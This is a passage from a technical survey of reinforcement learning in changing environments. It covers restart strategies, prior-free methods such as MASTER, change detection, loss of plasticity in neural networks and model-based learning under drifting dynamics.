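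A bigger problem for redrawn rows is that a full restart discards the estimates of 29 unchanged rows when only one has changed. Neither $L$ nor $V$ reflects this waste, because neither counts how many rows change at once. With η = 0.0001, an agent that restarted after every change would try each pair about 11 times between restarts, if it divided its steps evenly. An agent that forgot each row separately would try each pair about 333 times before that pair's row changed, and its estimates would be roughly five times as accurate.

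### Restarts that keep some knowledge

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak et al., 2025) identifies two flaws in RestartQ-UCB. Each restart erases everything the algorithm has learned, and restarts happen on schedule even when the current policy still works. The paper proposes three changes to reduce this waste.

A partial restart raises each action value only by as much as changes in the process could have raised it. If $V_r$ and $V_p$ are the reward and transition parts of the variation budget, and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest action value, then the best achievable value of an action can change by at most $V_r + \tfrac12 V_p Q_{\max}$. Suppose an agent has learned a value of 0.4 in a five-step episode, with fixed rewards, $V_p = 0.2$ and $Q_{\max} = 1$. A partial restart raises the value to 0.5, while a full restart could raise it to as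 much as 5 and leave the agent with far more optimism to unlearn.

An adaptive restart happens only when it seems likely to pay off. The agent compares its reward over a recent stretch of episodes, $r_C$, with its reward over a stretch of the same length when it was first learning, $r_L$, and with its best stretch so far, $r_B$. If there is time for $n$ more stretches, it restarts when

$$n\,r_C < r_L + (n-1)\,r_B$$

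For example, suppose the agent now earns 50 per stretch, earned 40 while learning, and has earned 90 at its best. It restarts if more than 1.25 stretches remain.

A selective restart adjusts only some entries of the table. When the agent returns to a state and tries an action again, it compares the action's new target with the one from its last visit. If the difference is smaller than the limit used in partial restarts, the agent raises the values of the earlier actions that led to that state when the target has risen, and lowers them when it has fallen. This comes closest to what redrawn rows require, because it leaves most of the table unchanged.

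Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods in two environments: a random process with five states and five actions that kept drifting towards new random targets, and a combination lock with sparse rewards, designed to be hard to explore. Combining partial and adaptive restarts reduced RestartQ-UCB's dynamic regret by 74 percent in the random process and by 45 percent in an abruptly changing lock. Selective restarts reduced regret by 91 percent in the lock, but that comparison also replaced RestartQ-UCB with a different Q-learning method, so the restarts may not account for the whole reduction.

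In the same experiments, plain RestartQ-UCB did best with its exploration bonuses set to zero. The proof of its guarantee fails without those bonuses, so the theory requires more optimism than these small problems needed.

Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the new methods also have weaknesses. Partial restarts need a good estimate of the variation budget. Adaptive restarts miss any change that doesn't reduce the agent's reward, such as an improvement to a route it isn't using. Selective restarts did very well early on but began to accumulate regret after several thousand episodes, and their update rule has no supporting proof. The results are promising, but they come from only two environments and five runs of each trial.

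### The computing cost of staying current

An agent that knows exactly which row has changed still has to work out how to respond, because one new row can change the value of almost every state. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how much computing time this takes when the agent knows the whole process and has nothing left to learn from experience.

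Papadimitriou and Peng consider the smallest possible changes, each moving probability from one next state to another in a single row. The agent has to keep an up-to-date estimate of the most reward it could earn in an episode of $H$ steps. The estimate only has to distinguish a reward of at least $H/4$ from one of at most $H/100$. They prove that, in the worst case, the average time per change is almost proportional to $SAH$, and so to the number of states, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false.

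The proof turns a problem about sets, called Max-IP, into a changing decision process:

1. Take two collections of $n$ sets, $B_1, \dots, B_n$ and $C_1, \dots, C_n$, whose elements all come from a small pool. Either some $C$ set lies entirely inside some $B$ set, or every $C$ set has only a tiny overlap with every $B$ set. The task is to tell which. Comparing all pairs takes about $n^2$ steps, and SETH implies that no method is much faster.
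2. Build a process in which the agent chooses a $B$ set and then lands on a random element of it. The element leads to a reward only if it belongs to $C_1$. The best policy therefore earns a lot only if some $B$ set has a large overlap with $C_1$.
3. Change the rows so that the elements of $C_2$ lead to the reward instead, then those of $C_3$, and so on. Because the pool is small, each switch takes few changes.
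4. After $n$ switches, the agent's estimates have solved the set problem. If this takes about $n^2$ steps of computing and only slightly more than $n$ changes, the average change takes about $n$ steps, which is close to the number of states.

Repeating the choice in several layers widens the difference in reward to the required $H/4$ against $H/100$.

Adding a new action is much easier to handle. A new action can only raise the value of a state, so the agent can wait until the rise is large enough to matter before passing it on to earlier states. Keeping its estimate accurate to within $\epsilon$ takes about $H^5/\epsilon^3$ time per new action on average, regardless of the number of states.

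Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem concerns computing time, not data, though it leads them to suggest that restarting may be better than updating. An agent can recompute all its action values from scratch and still keep its estimates of the 29 rows that haven't changed. In an environment with ten states, the recomputation takes almost no time.

### After the refutation of SETH

SETH concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most $k$ variables. The hypothesis was that for large enough $k$, no method is much faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published algorithms that refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$,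 which is far below $2^n$ for large $n$.

The theorem of Papadimitriou and Peng is still valid as an "unless" statement, but it no longer rules anything out. Its conclusion may still be true, and the new algorithms don't provide a fast way to update action values. They don't even help with $k$-SAT in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

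The reduction may still be useful, because it starts from Max-IP and uses SETH only to show that Max-IP is hard. The last step also requires less than the theorem about Max-IP provides. It requires only that no algorithm can quickly distinguish the case where some $C$ set lies inside a $B$ set from the case where no $C$ set shares more than 2 percent of its elements with any $B$ set. Any other reason to believe that distinguishing these cases takes nearly $n^2$ steps would restore the result.

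The most natural candidate is the orthogonal vectors conjecture. It concerns the problem of taking two lists of $n$ short vectors of zeros and ones and finding two vectors, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. Under the conjecture, no method is much faster than comparing all pairs. The problem is also about overlapping sets, so it seems possible to prove a version of the theorem from this conjecture, although Papadimitriou and Peng don't state one.

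SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the reverse implication isn't known. The refutation of SETH therefore doesn't by itself refute the conjecture, though it removes one of the main reasons to believe it. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), several core conjectures in this field were refuted within a few weeks that October, which is a reason for caution about the others. A lower bound based on the orthogonal vectors conjecture would be as uncertain as the conjecture itself.

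The Satisfiability Hypothesis, another proposed replacement, is too weak for this purpose. It dates from 1990 and rules out algorithms for 3-SAT that run in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many older hardness results can be based on it instead. But a faster method for Max-IP would lead only to a $k$-SAT algorithm with a running time like $2^{0.99n}$. Such an algorithm would have contradicted SETH, but it is compatible with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and the algorithms of October 2026 are already faster.

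## Can an algorithm adapt without being told the rate of change?

To choose a window or a restart schedule, a designer needs the variation budget $V$ or the number of changes $L$, but rarely knows either. To see what a wrong guess costs, take the earlier example with $T$ = 10,000 and $V$ = 10, where the best plan is to restart every 100 steps. The same formula, which leaves out constants, gives these estimates of regret:

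| Steps between restarts | Cost of relearning | Cost of stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ten times too short) | 3,162 | 100 | 3,262 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 (ten times too long) | 316 | 10,000 | 10,316 |

Restarting too often raises the bound on total loss by 63 percent. Restarting too rarely pushes the bound above 10,000, the most an agent can lose if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee becomes useless. The best interval between restarts is proportional to $V^{-2/3}$, so a designer would have to underestimate $V$ about 32-fold to restart that rarely. Overestimating $V$ by the same factor does much less harm.

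A designer who doesn't know $V$ could choose the window size without it. Cheung and colleagues show that their sliding-window method, with a window proportional to $\sqrt T$, has regret of at most about $V\,T^{3/4}$, compared with $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for the best window. For $V = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,778.

### Letting a bandit algorithm choose the window

Cheung and colleagues also propose bandit-over-reinforcement-learning, which tries out different windows during the run:

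1. The designer cuts the run into equal blocks and lists some candidate settings, each a window length paired with an amount of extra optimism.
2. At the start of each block, a bandit algorithm picks a setting.
3. The sliding-window learner starts afresh with that setting and controls the agent until the block ends.
4. The bandit algorithm receives the block's total reward and adjusts its chances of picking each setting.

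Each block starts in whatever state the previous one ended in, so earlier choices affect later rewards. The best setting can also change from block to block. Cheung and colleagues therefore use EXP3.P, a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds even if an opponent sets the rewards in response to the algorithm's past choices. The regret is about $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, the same rate as with a known budget.

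Mao and colleagues apply the idea to RestartQ-UCB, their Q-learning method with scheduled restarts. The new version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, divides the run into phases of $\sqrt{HT}$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. In each phase, EXP3.P picks a restart frequency from a short list, and RestartQ-UCB runs from scratch with that frequency. The regret is about

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}V^{1/3}HT^{2/3} + H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$$

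where $H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$ is the price of not knowing $V$.

This search is slow. A run of a million steps with ten-step episodes has only 32 phases in which to compare 10 candidate frequencies. Under Mao and colleagues' formula for the amount of exploration, EXP3.P would pick a frequency uniformly at random, regardless of past results, in about 60 percent of the phases. Not knowing $V$ adds 0.18 to the regret per step, before constants.

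If rows are redrawn at a constant resampling rate η, the same restart frequency is best throughout, so finding it should be easier than in the worst case that EXP3.P allows for. Full restarts would still be wasteful, though.

### Running copies at several time scales

MASTER, the method in Wei and Luo's *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), restarts only when its data are hard to reconcile with a fixed environment, so it needs no preset schedule. It can use many existing learning algorithms as its base learner, provided that they predict the best achievable reward at each step and err on the high side. In a fixed environment, these predictions must exceed the rewards the agent receives by no more than a small margin on average, typically about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps.

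If the environment gets worse, the agent's reward falls well below the predictions, so a single learner is enough to notice. Improvements are harder to notice, because a learner that has settled on a policy seldom tries other actions. MASTER therefore keeps starting fresh copies of the base learner, which explore everything again:

1. It takes a block of $2^n$ steps and starts one copy that lasts for the whole block.
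2. It divides the block into stretches of each smaller power of two, and gives some of them their own copy at random. In a block of 1,024 steps, a stretch of 256 steps typically gets a copy with probability 1/2, a stretch of 64 steps with probability 1/4, and a stretch of 16 steps with probability 1/8.
3. At each step, the shortest copy in progress chooses the action and learns from the result, while the others pause.
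4. When a copy finishes, MASTER compares the average reward during its stretch with the lowest prediction so far in the block. If the reward is much higher, something has probably improved.
5. At every step, MASTER also compares the average reward since the block began with the average prediction. If the reward is much lower, something has probably got worse.
6. After detecting a change, MASTER discards everything and begins again with a block of one step. If a block ends without a detection, the next one is twice as long.

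Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, and long copies can reveal changes too small to distinguish from noise in a short stretch.

For bandits and episodic processes, Wei and Luo prove that the regret of MASTER is about

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\ V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\right\}$$

if we leave out factors for the size of the problem. MASTER achieves this without knowing $L$ or $V$. Apart from bandits with a finite list of actions, no earlier method had reached $\sqrt{LT}$ even when it was given $L$.

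The result is weaker for processes that run without episodes, such as the redrawn-row environment. There, MASTER needs an upper limit on the diameter $D$, and the $\sqrt{LT}$ part of its bound becomes $DS\sqrt{ALT}$. If the designer knows $L$ or $V$ but not the diameter, MASTER can start from a guess of 1 and double it whenever there have been more restarts than the known amount of change can explain. If the designer knows none of the three, Wei and Luo use bandit-over-reinforcement-learning, which adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to the bound. They leave open whether another method could avoid this extra regret.

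For redrawn rows with η = 0.0001 and an assumed diameter of 10, $DS\sqrt{ALT}$ is 9.5 per step over 250,000 steps, even without constants. The loss per step can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative too.

Mao and colleagues criticise MASTER for using a lot of memory, since it has to maintain many copies and switch among them. But the number of copies in progress at once grows only with the logarithm of the block length, and is at most 11 in a block of 1,024 steps. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) extends this kind of detection to agents that care about the variability of their reward as well as its average. The detection test then has to account for the agent's attitude to risk.

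### Can MASTER's tests ever trigger?

To keep false alarms rare, MASTER ignores any difference between rewards and predictions that is below a threshold. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate that the thresholds are too high for any change to trigger a restart in a run of practical length. After a copy that lasts $t$ steps, the threshold for detecting an improvement is at least

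$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt t}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The threshold for a decline is a third as high. But rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1.

Even in the most favourable case, where a copy lasts for the whole run and $\delta$ is close to 1, the threshold for an improvement doesn't fall to 1 until $T$ reaches 1.24 billion steps. In a run of 250,000 steps, it is about 25. Gerogiannis and colleagues give the 1.24 billion figure for the two tests together. By their formula, the test for declines alone could trigger once $T$ reaches about 80 million steps, which is still far longer than most experiments.

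These numbers are much higher under less favourable assumptions. With the base learner that Wei and Luo suggest for bandits, a problem with just two actions needs at least 143 billion steps. The regret bound is also useful only for very long runs. When Gerogiannis and colleagues restore the constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds $T$ for every run of up to $4\times10^{14}$ steps.

If its tests never trigger, MASTER just starts new learners at random times and sometimes returns to old ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it on five-action bandits for up to 100,000 steps, with 4,000 runs per setting, and it never declared a change. On the easier of the two problems they tested, its regret closely matched that of an ordinary bandit algorithm restarted with probability 0.05 at every step.

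They recommend quickest change detection, a branch of statistics for spotting changes soon after they happen. Their detector checks, for each possible time of a change, whether separate averages before and after it fit the data much better than a single average. The next table shows how many changes GLR-klUCB, an existing bandit method that uses this detector, declared on average when changes were evenly spaced over 100,000 steps. In the hard version, the worst action becomes the best by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05.

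| Actual changes | Declared by MASTER | Declared by GLR-klUCB, changes of 0.1 to 0.4 | Declared by GLR-klUCB, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 137 | 84 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98 | 148 |

The detector misses most changes when they are frequent or subtle, but the methods that used it consistently had the lowest regret. GLR-klUCB regularly forces the agent to try every action so that the detector has fresh data. Simpler versions without forced tries did even better on the easier problem. Gerogiannis and colleagues also propose a baseline that restarts at random moments, but the designer has to know how often changes occur to set its restart probability.

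The threshold calculation applies to every base learner that meets Wei and Luo's assumptions, but the experiments cover only bandits. Gerogiannis and colleagues also leave out processes without episodes, where MASTER has another reason to restart, namely that the base learner has had to widen its confidence regions too much. The method might work well if a designer lowered the thresholds by hand, but the proof would no longer apply. The criticism therefore weakens MASTER's guarantee more than it weakens the idea of using fresh copies to look for improvements.

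### Detecting a change and recalling an old policy

When a few sets of conditions, or contexts, keep returning, an agent can reuse what it learned earlier instead of restarting after each change. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) describes an agent that keeps several models of its environment, each with its own estimates of transitions and rewards. The agent acts on the model that best predicts recent experience, and creates a new one if they all predict badly. It therefore doesn't need to know the number of contexts in advance.

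Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the rule for creating models is a heuristic. Their alternative, Context Q-learning, stores only a table of action values for each context:

1. The agent runs Q-learning on the current table, with some random exploration.
2. It records each state, reward and next state.
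3. A statistical test searches the record for a point where the distribution of these triples changes.
4. When the test finds one, the agent switches to the table for the next context and starts a new record.

If the environment returns to an earlier context, the agent continues from its old table. The agent doesn't know when changes will happen or what each context is like, but it must know the order of the contexts. Each context must also last long enough to provide plenty of data.

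Padakandla and colleagues tested the detector on random decision processes with a single change at step 1,000 of 2,000. In one test, the agent knew the best policy for each context and took a random action 10 percent of the time. The detector placed the change at step 999.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 26 steps, so some of its estimates must have fallen before the change. A rival detector averaged 1,008.7, with a standard deviation of 32. These results show that the detector can date a change accurately in a record of 2,000 steps, but not how soon an agent would notice one.

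The method was also applied to a sensor's energy use and to traffic signals, which suit it because peak and off-peak conditions alternate in a known order.

Random exploration is essential here because, as Padakandla and colleagues point out, the old and new contexts may produce the same transitions and rewards as long as the agent follows the best policy for the old one.

The adaptive restarts of Nonaka and colleagues can also miss such changes, but they don't need a variation budget. To decide how long a stretch of rewards to compare, the agent counts the updates to its table that change the best action in a state and the updates that don't. It considers learning finished when the second count reaches $H^2$ before the first does, and uses the number of episodes this took as the length of the stretch. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive restarts can do worse than scheduled ones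 in some environments, and suggest adding occasional scheduled restarts.

### How long does a redrawn row stay unnoticed?

With redrawn rows, an agent can see a change directly only when it tries the affected action in the affected state. If it does this with probability $p$ at each step, the average wait is $1/p$ steps. The row may change again during the wait. The chance that the agent sees the new row at least once before the next redraw is about

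$$\frac{p}{p+\eta}$$

Suppose the agent takes a random action on 10 percent of steps and otherwise follows its preferred policy. With three actions, it tries each non-preferred action on one in 30 visits to a state. It spends 10 percent of its time in a common state and 1 percent in a rare one.

| Row | Average wait (steps) | Chance of seeing it, η = 0.0001 | Chance of seeing it, η = 0.001 | Chance of seeing it, η = 0.01 |
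|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred action, common state | 11 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Neglected action, common state | 300 | 97% | 77% | 25% |
| Neglected action, rare state | 3,000 | 77% | 25% | 3% |

The agent could shorten the longest waits by checking every row in turn, but this would be slow. With a diameter of 12, each of the 30 state-action pairs could take an average of up to 12 steps to reach and one more to test, so a full round could take about 390 steps on average. Even at η = 0.0001, some row changes every 334 steps on average, so the next redraw would usually come before the round was over.

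The agent takes much less time to recognise a change than it spends waiting for its first look at the changed row. A new row is equally likely to lead to any of the ten states, so nine times out of ten its first outcome differs from the old row's most likely one. As the earlier belief calculation showed, one surprise after a long gap can raise the probability of a change to about one half, and a second is usually enough to conclude that the row has changed. The agent can try again the next time it passes through the state, which takes about ten steps for a common state.

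A detector that monitors only the agent's overall reward is much slower. Suppose a redraw lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.45. In the earlier four-state example, the reward per step has a standard deviation of 0.73 before the redraw. If successive rewards were independent, the agent would need about 1,900 steps before a drop of 0.05 equaled three standard errors. At η = 0.0001, five or six other rows would have changed by then.

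A detector that pools all transitions, as in Context Q-learning, has a similar problem. A row the agent rarely samples contributes few of those transitions, so a change in it barely affects their overall distribution. That distribution also depends on the agent's policy, which Q-learning keeps changing, so the detector could flag the agent's own learning as a change in the environment.

### Which approach suits redrawn rows?

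These delays are a reason to use a separate detector for each row. When a detector finds a change, the agent should discard its estimate of that row, keep the other 29 and recompute its policy. Stored policies wouldn't help, because old conditions practically never return. The selective restarts of Nonaka and colleagues are also local, but the agent must know the variation budget to use them.

The agent can learn the rate of change from the detectors. All 30 rows share the same η, so a redraw detected in any row is evidence about the rate for all of them. After 50 redraws, a simple count would give η to within about 14 percent, and at η = 0.0001 that many occur in roughly 17,000 steps. The agent has to allow for the time each row went untried, because several redraws can go undetected during a long gap. It could then use its estimate of η to decide how far to trust old data and how often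 to re-test neglected actions.

MASTER is poorly suited to redrawn rows, even with lower thresholds. Each new copy has to relearn all 30 rows to find the one that changed, and a copy that lasts 64 steps can try each state-action pair only about twice.

A bandit algorithm that chooses among candidate settings is more promising for an ordinary Q-learner, which has no detectors. It could set the step size and the optimistic boost and keep the table of action values between blocks, although the existing proofs assume a fresh start in every block. The list of candidates would have to be short. Kumar and colleagues compared 63 combinations of the two settings. Trying each once in a run of 250,000 steps would leave fewer than 4,000 steps per combination, which is less than half the average lifetime of a row at η = 0.0001.

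## How well do neural networks keep up with changing dynamics?

A table has a separate entry for each state and action. Robots face far too many states for that, so designers usually replace the table with a neural network, which calculates action values, or the actions themselves, from a description of the state. The network uses the same weights, its adjustable numbers, for every state, so each update affects the output for many states, and past training affects how easily the network can learn something new.

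### Why a constant step size isn't enough

In a table, a step size of 0.1 always moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target, however long the agent has been learning. A network learns by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. If the output is $f$ and the target is $y$, a small step changes the output by about

$$\alpha\,(y-f)\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

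where $w_i$ are the weights. For a table, the sum is always 1. For a network, it depends on the current weights, so training can make it shrink.

Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. A unit is called dead if it outputs zero for everything the agent encounters. The derivatives for its weights are then all zero, so those weights stop changing, whatever the step size. If 100 units contribute equally to the sum and 60 of them die, a step size of 0.1 has only the effect that 0.04 had before.

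Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use "loss of plasticity" to mean a network's declining ability to learn from new data as training continues. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old data. Loss of plasticity is especially harmful when old conditions never return, because the agent then depends entirely on new learning.

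Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 scrambled versions of the MNIST digits, one after another. Accuracy first rose from task to task and then fell steadily. With a step size of 0.01, up to a quarter of the units were dead by the end. The weights also grew, and the units' outputs became more redundant. Accuracy still declined when the scrambling changed only once per million images. These three symptoms don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without making the symptoms noticeably worse.

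### An ant on a changing floor

Dohare and colleagues also tested changing dynamics, using a simulated ant-like robot. The agent controls the torque at eight joints. It earns reward for moving forward and for each step it lasts, and loses some for large actions and strong contact forces. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. After every 2 million steps, once the current episode ends, the simulation draws a new coefficient of friction between the feet and the floor, from 0.02 to 2.00 on a logarithmic scale. A value below 0.2 is therefore as likely as one above it. To walk as fast as possible, the agent has to relearn its gait after each change.

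The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that adjusts a policy network in small steps. Over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, and then got worse and worse.

Part of the trouble came from Adam, the usual method for setting the size of each weight's update. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With its standard settings, the second average reacts much more slowly than the first, so a sudden, very large gradient produces an update of about 3.2 times the nominal step size. Dohare and colleagues made both averages react equally slowly, which cut the update from such a gradient to 0.1 times the step size. PPO then performed much better, but its performance still declined substantially after the first two changes.

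Two additions largely prevented the decline. One was L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The other was continual backpropagation, combined with a weaker penalty. After each ordinary update, continual backpropagation does the following in every layer:

1. It updates a score for each unit: a running average of the size of the unit's output, multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
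2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, which in this experiment meant fewer than 10,000 updates old.
3. It replaces a tiny fraction of the remaining units, choosing those with the lowest scores. The fraction was 1 in 10,000 per update, or about one unit every 39 updates in a layer of 256.
4. It gives each replacement random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the output at first.

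This is a kind of selective restart for networks. A full restart would erase everything PPO had learned, and PPO keeps little past data to relearn from.

On its own, the penalty worked only when it was strong, and the weights then stayed so small that the agent was stuck with a mediocre policy. Performance also still declined somewhat on a simulated walking robot. Combining the penalty with continual backpropagation worked on all three robots that Dohare and colleagues tested, although the result was sensitive to the replacement rate.

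PPO also failed when the friction never changed, so the changes in friction weren't the main cause of its failure. When Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, the ant was failing in every episode. They attribute the collapse to the agent forgetting a good policy and then being unable to relearn one. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its own behaviour and therefore its data, which can damage a network's ability to learn even in a fixed environment. Experiments of this kind typically stop at about 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse.

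### What researchers have found since

Neural networks may handle abrupt changes worse than gradual ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) shows in theory and experiments that networks can keep their plasticity, or ability to learn, when their environment changes gradually. When the original changes were abrupt, blending each task into the next reduced the loss of plasticity. A designer who controls the training data can blend tasks this way, but an agent can't slow down the changes in its environment.

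Even gradual change can do harm. In another of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, one bit of the input flipped at a time, and the network's error rose for all six types of unit they tried. That network had only five hidden units, so the result may not hold for large ones.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions also significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Adjusting exploration to suit how fast the dynamics change may therefore affect the network's ability to learn as well.

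In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. Noise sped up plasticity loss in harder tasks but could help preserve plasticity in easier ones. Methods that protect plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks. In the hardest settings, however, the main problem was unstable learning of action values, which refreshing the network's units may not fix.

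### Fast and slow successor features

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, by Chua, Precup and Richards, finds that under continual drift, agents suffer more from unstable learning than from a lack of plasticity. This seems to contradict the conclusion of Dohare and colleagues.

Successor features split an action value into a part that depends on the dynamics and a part that depends on the reward. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of features of a state, and suppose the reward for reaching $s$ is the weighted sum $\phi(s)\cdot w$. The successor features $\psi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action value is then

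$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)\cdot w$$

In the earlier four-state example, one feature is enough. It is 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 otherwise, and its weight $w$ is the reward for an arrival.

| Action at the hub | $\psi$ before the redraw | $\psi$ after | Action value before | Action value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go left | 3.19 | 1.16 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| go right | 2.62 | 1.78 | 4.07 | 4.76 |

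Both successor features fell, so the rise in the value of going right came entirely from $w$. An ordinary table of action values mixes these two effects.

Chua and colleagues used networks to learn ten features and their successor features. They also kept a chain of copies of the successor-feature network's weights, a method they call synaptic consolidation. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. After each step, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours, and copies further down the chain move more slowly. The first copy can adapt quickly, while the slower ones keep pulling it back towards what it learned over a longer period.

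They tested it on four simulated bodies, from a half-cheetah to a humanoid, in runs of 2 million steps. The body's mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy sine wave. In a second environment, an agent had to find coloured boxes in four rooms with a slippery floor, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one with a probability that varied between 0 and 0.45.

Consolidation outperformed methods that reset units or whole layers, on average over five runs. On the simulated bodies, continual backpropagation generally did no better than the unmodified learner, and it collapsed completely on the humanoid. Consolidating successor features worked best on all four bodies under the largest changes in mass, but consolidating ordinary action values was generally better when the changes were a quarter of that size. Using six or more copies helped more than using three. Consolidation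 still did better when the competing networks were made larger.

The disagreement with Dohare and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Each run in Chua and colleagues' study lasts only as long as a single friction setting in Dohare and colleagues' ant experiment, and standard PPO also did well in that period. Chua and colleagues' agents stored up to a million past steps and trained on them repeatedly, and Dohare and colleagues note that a large store of old data can hide the effect of new data. Chua and colleagues also measured reward, not plasticity itself. Their results show that stability matters in the first 2 million steps of gradual drift, but they can't show whether consolidation prevents a collapse after 20 million.

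The sine wave also favours stability, because it keeps returning to earlier masses. Chua and colleagues therefore tried Ornstein–Uhlenbeck drift, the continuous-time version of AR(1) drift, which has no regular period. Successor features then lost their advantage on the quadruped and the humanoid, performing about as well as action values. Randomly redrawn dynamics are even less predictable, so there is little reason to expect an advantage there.

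### Learned models and old data

An agent can also use a network to predict the next state, and then plan with this learned model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the variation-budget theory to this case. In its setting, states and actions are continuous, and the dynamics change only between episodes. The variation budget $V$ is the sum of the changes in the function that predicts the next state.

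The theory of Iten and colleagues uses Gaussian processes, models that give both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. This uncertainty shrinks as the model gets more data about a situation, even if the data are out of date. An agent that keeps all its data can therefore be confident in wrong predictions and fail to explore where it most needs to. Iten and colleagues prove that the prediction error is at most the usual uncertainty plus a term for the total drift since the oldest data in use.

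They then bound dynamic regret for an agent that keeps only the last $p$ of $N$ episodes. Leaving out constants and factors for the complexity of the dynamics, the bound is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt p} + p^{3/2}\,V$$

The first term is the regret from having little data, and the second is the regret from using old data. They are equal when $p = \sqrt{N/V}$, which gives regret of about $V^{1/4}N^{3/4}$. Cheung and colleagues' sliding-window method for the tabular case has the same rate. If the agent never discards data, $p$ is $N$ and the second term becomes $N^{3/2}V$. For a long run, this exceeds the largest possible regret unless the dynamics hardly change.

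Iten and colleagues conclude that limiting old data is necessary. Their theorem shows only that the guarantee fails without such a limit, since an upper bound can't prove that an agent does badly. Their experiments support the conclusion more directly.

For these, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and treated disagreement among the five as uncertainty. The agent earned a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagreed. One version emptied its store of data at regular intervals, and another used a sliding window. In the simulations, both versions also occasionally moved the weights of the model and the policy 20 percent of the way towards fresh random values. Larger moves hurt performance, especially when applied to the policy.

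Iten and colleagues made the motors of simulated robots weaken exponentially. Before the decay, agents that kept only some of their data did about as well as one that kept all of it. Afterwards, the agent that kept all its data accumulated much more regret. The researchers had to tune the amount of data to keep for each task, and the best amount ranged from about 20 episodes for a pendulum to 1,200 for a walking robot.

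Another test used a real remote-controlled car that had to turn and park. At full throttle, the best method was to slide into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle fell to a quarter of its original value over three episodes, which made sliding impractical. By episode 30, the agent that emptied its store of past data could park without sliding, while the agent that kept everything failed.

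However, the timing of the resets helped. The agent emptied its store every 15 episodes, and one reset discarded the old data almost as soon as the throttle began to fall. If the resets had come at episodes 10 and 25 instead, the agent would have used a mixture of old and new data for much longer.

### Adapting with fixed weights

A network can also adapt without changing its weights. Designers first train it on many different environments, with the history of recent states, actions and rewards as part of its input. The weights are then fixed, but the network's behaviour still changes as the history grows, because the weights contain a general rule for turning a history into actions. Run and Ding's survey calls this in-context reinforcement learning.

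Such an agent has no step size to set, but it has to work out which parts of its history still apply. After a change, the old records are still in its input and may outnumber the new ones. In principle, it can handle this better than an agent that uses a step size. A surprise after a long gap is much stronger evidence of a change than one after a single step, as the earlier example of a redrawn row showed, and a network that receives the whole history could learn to take the gap into account.

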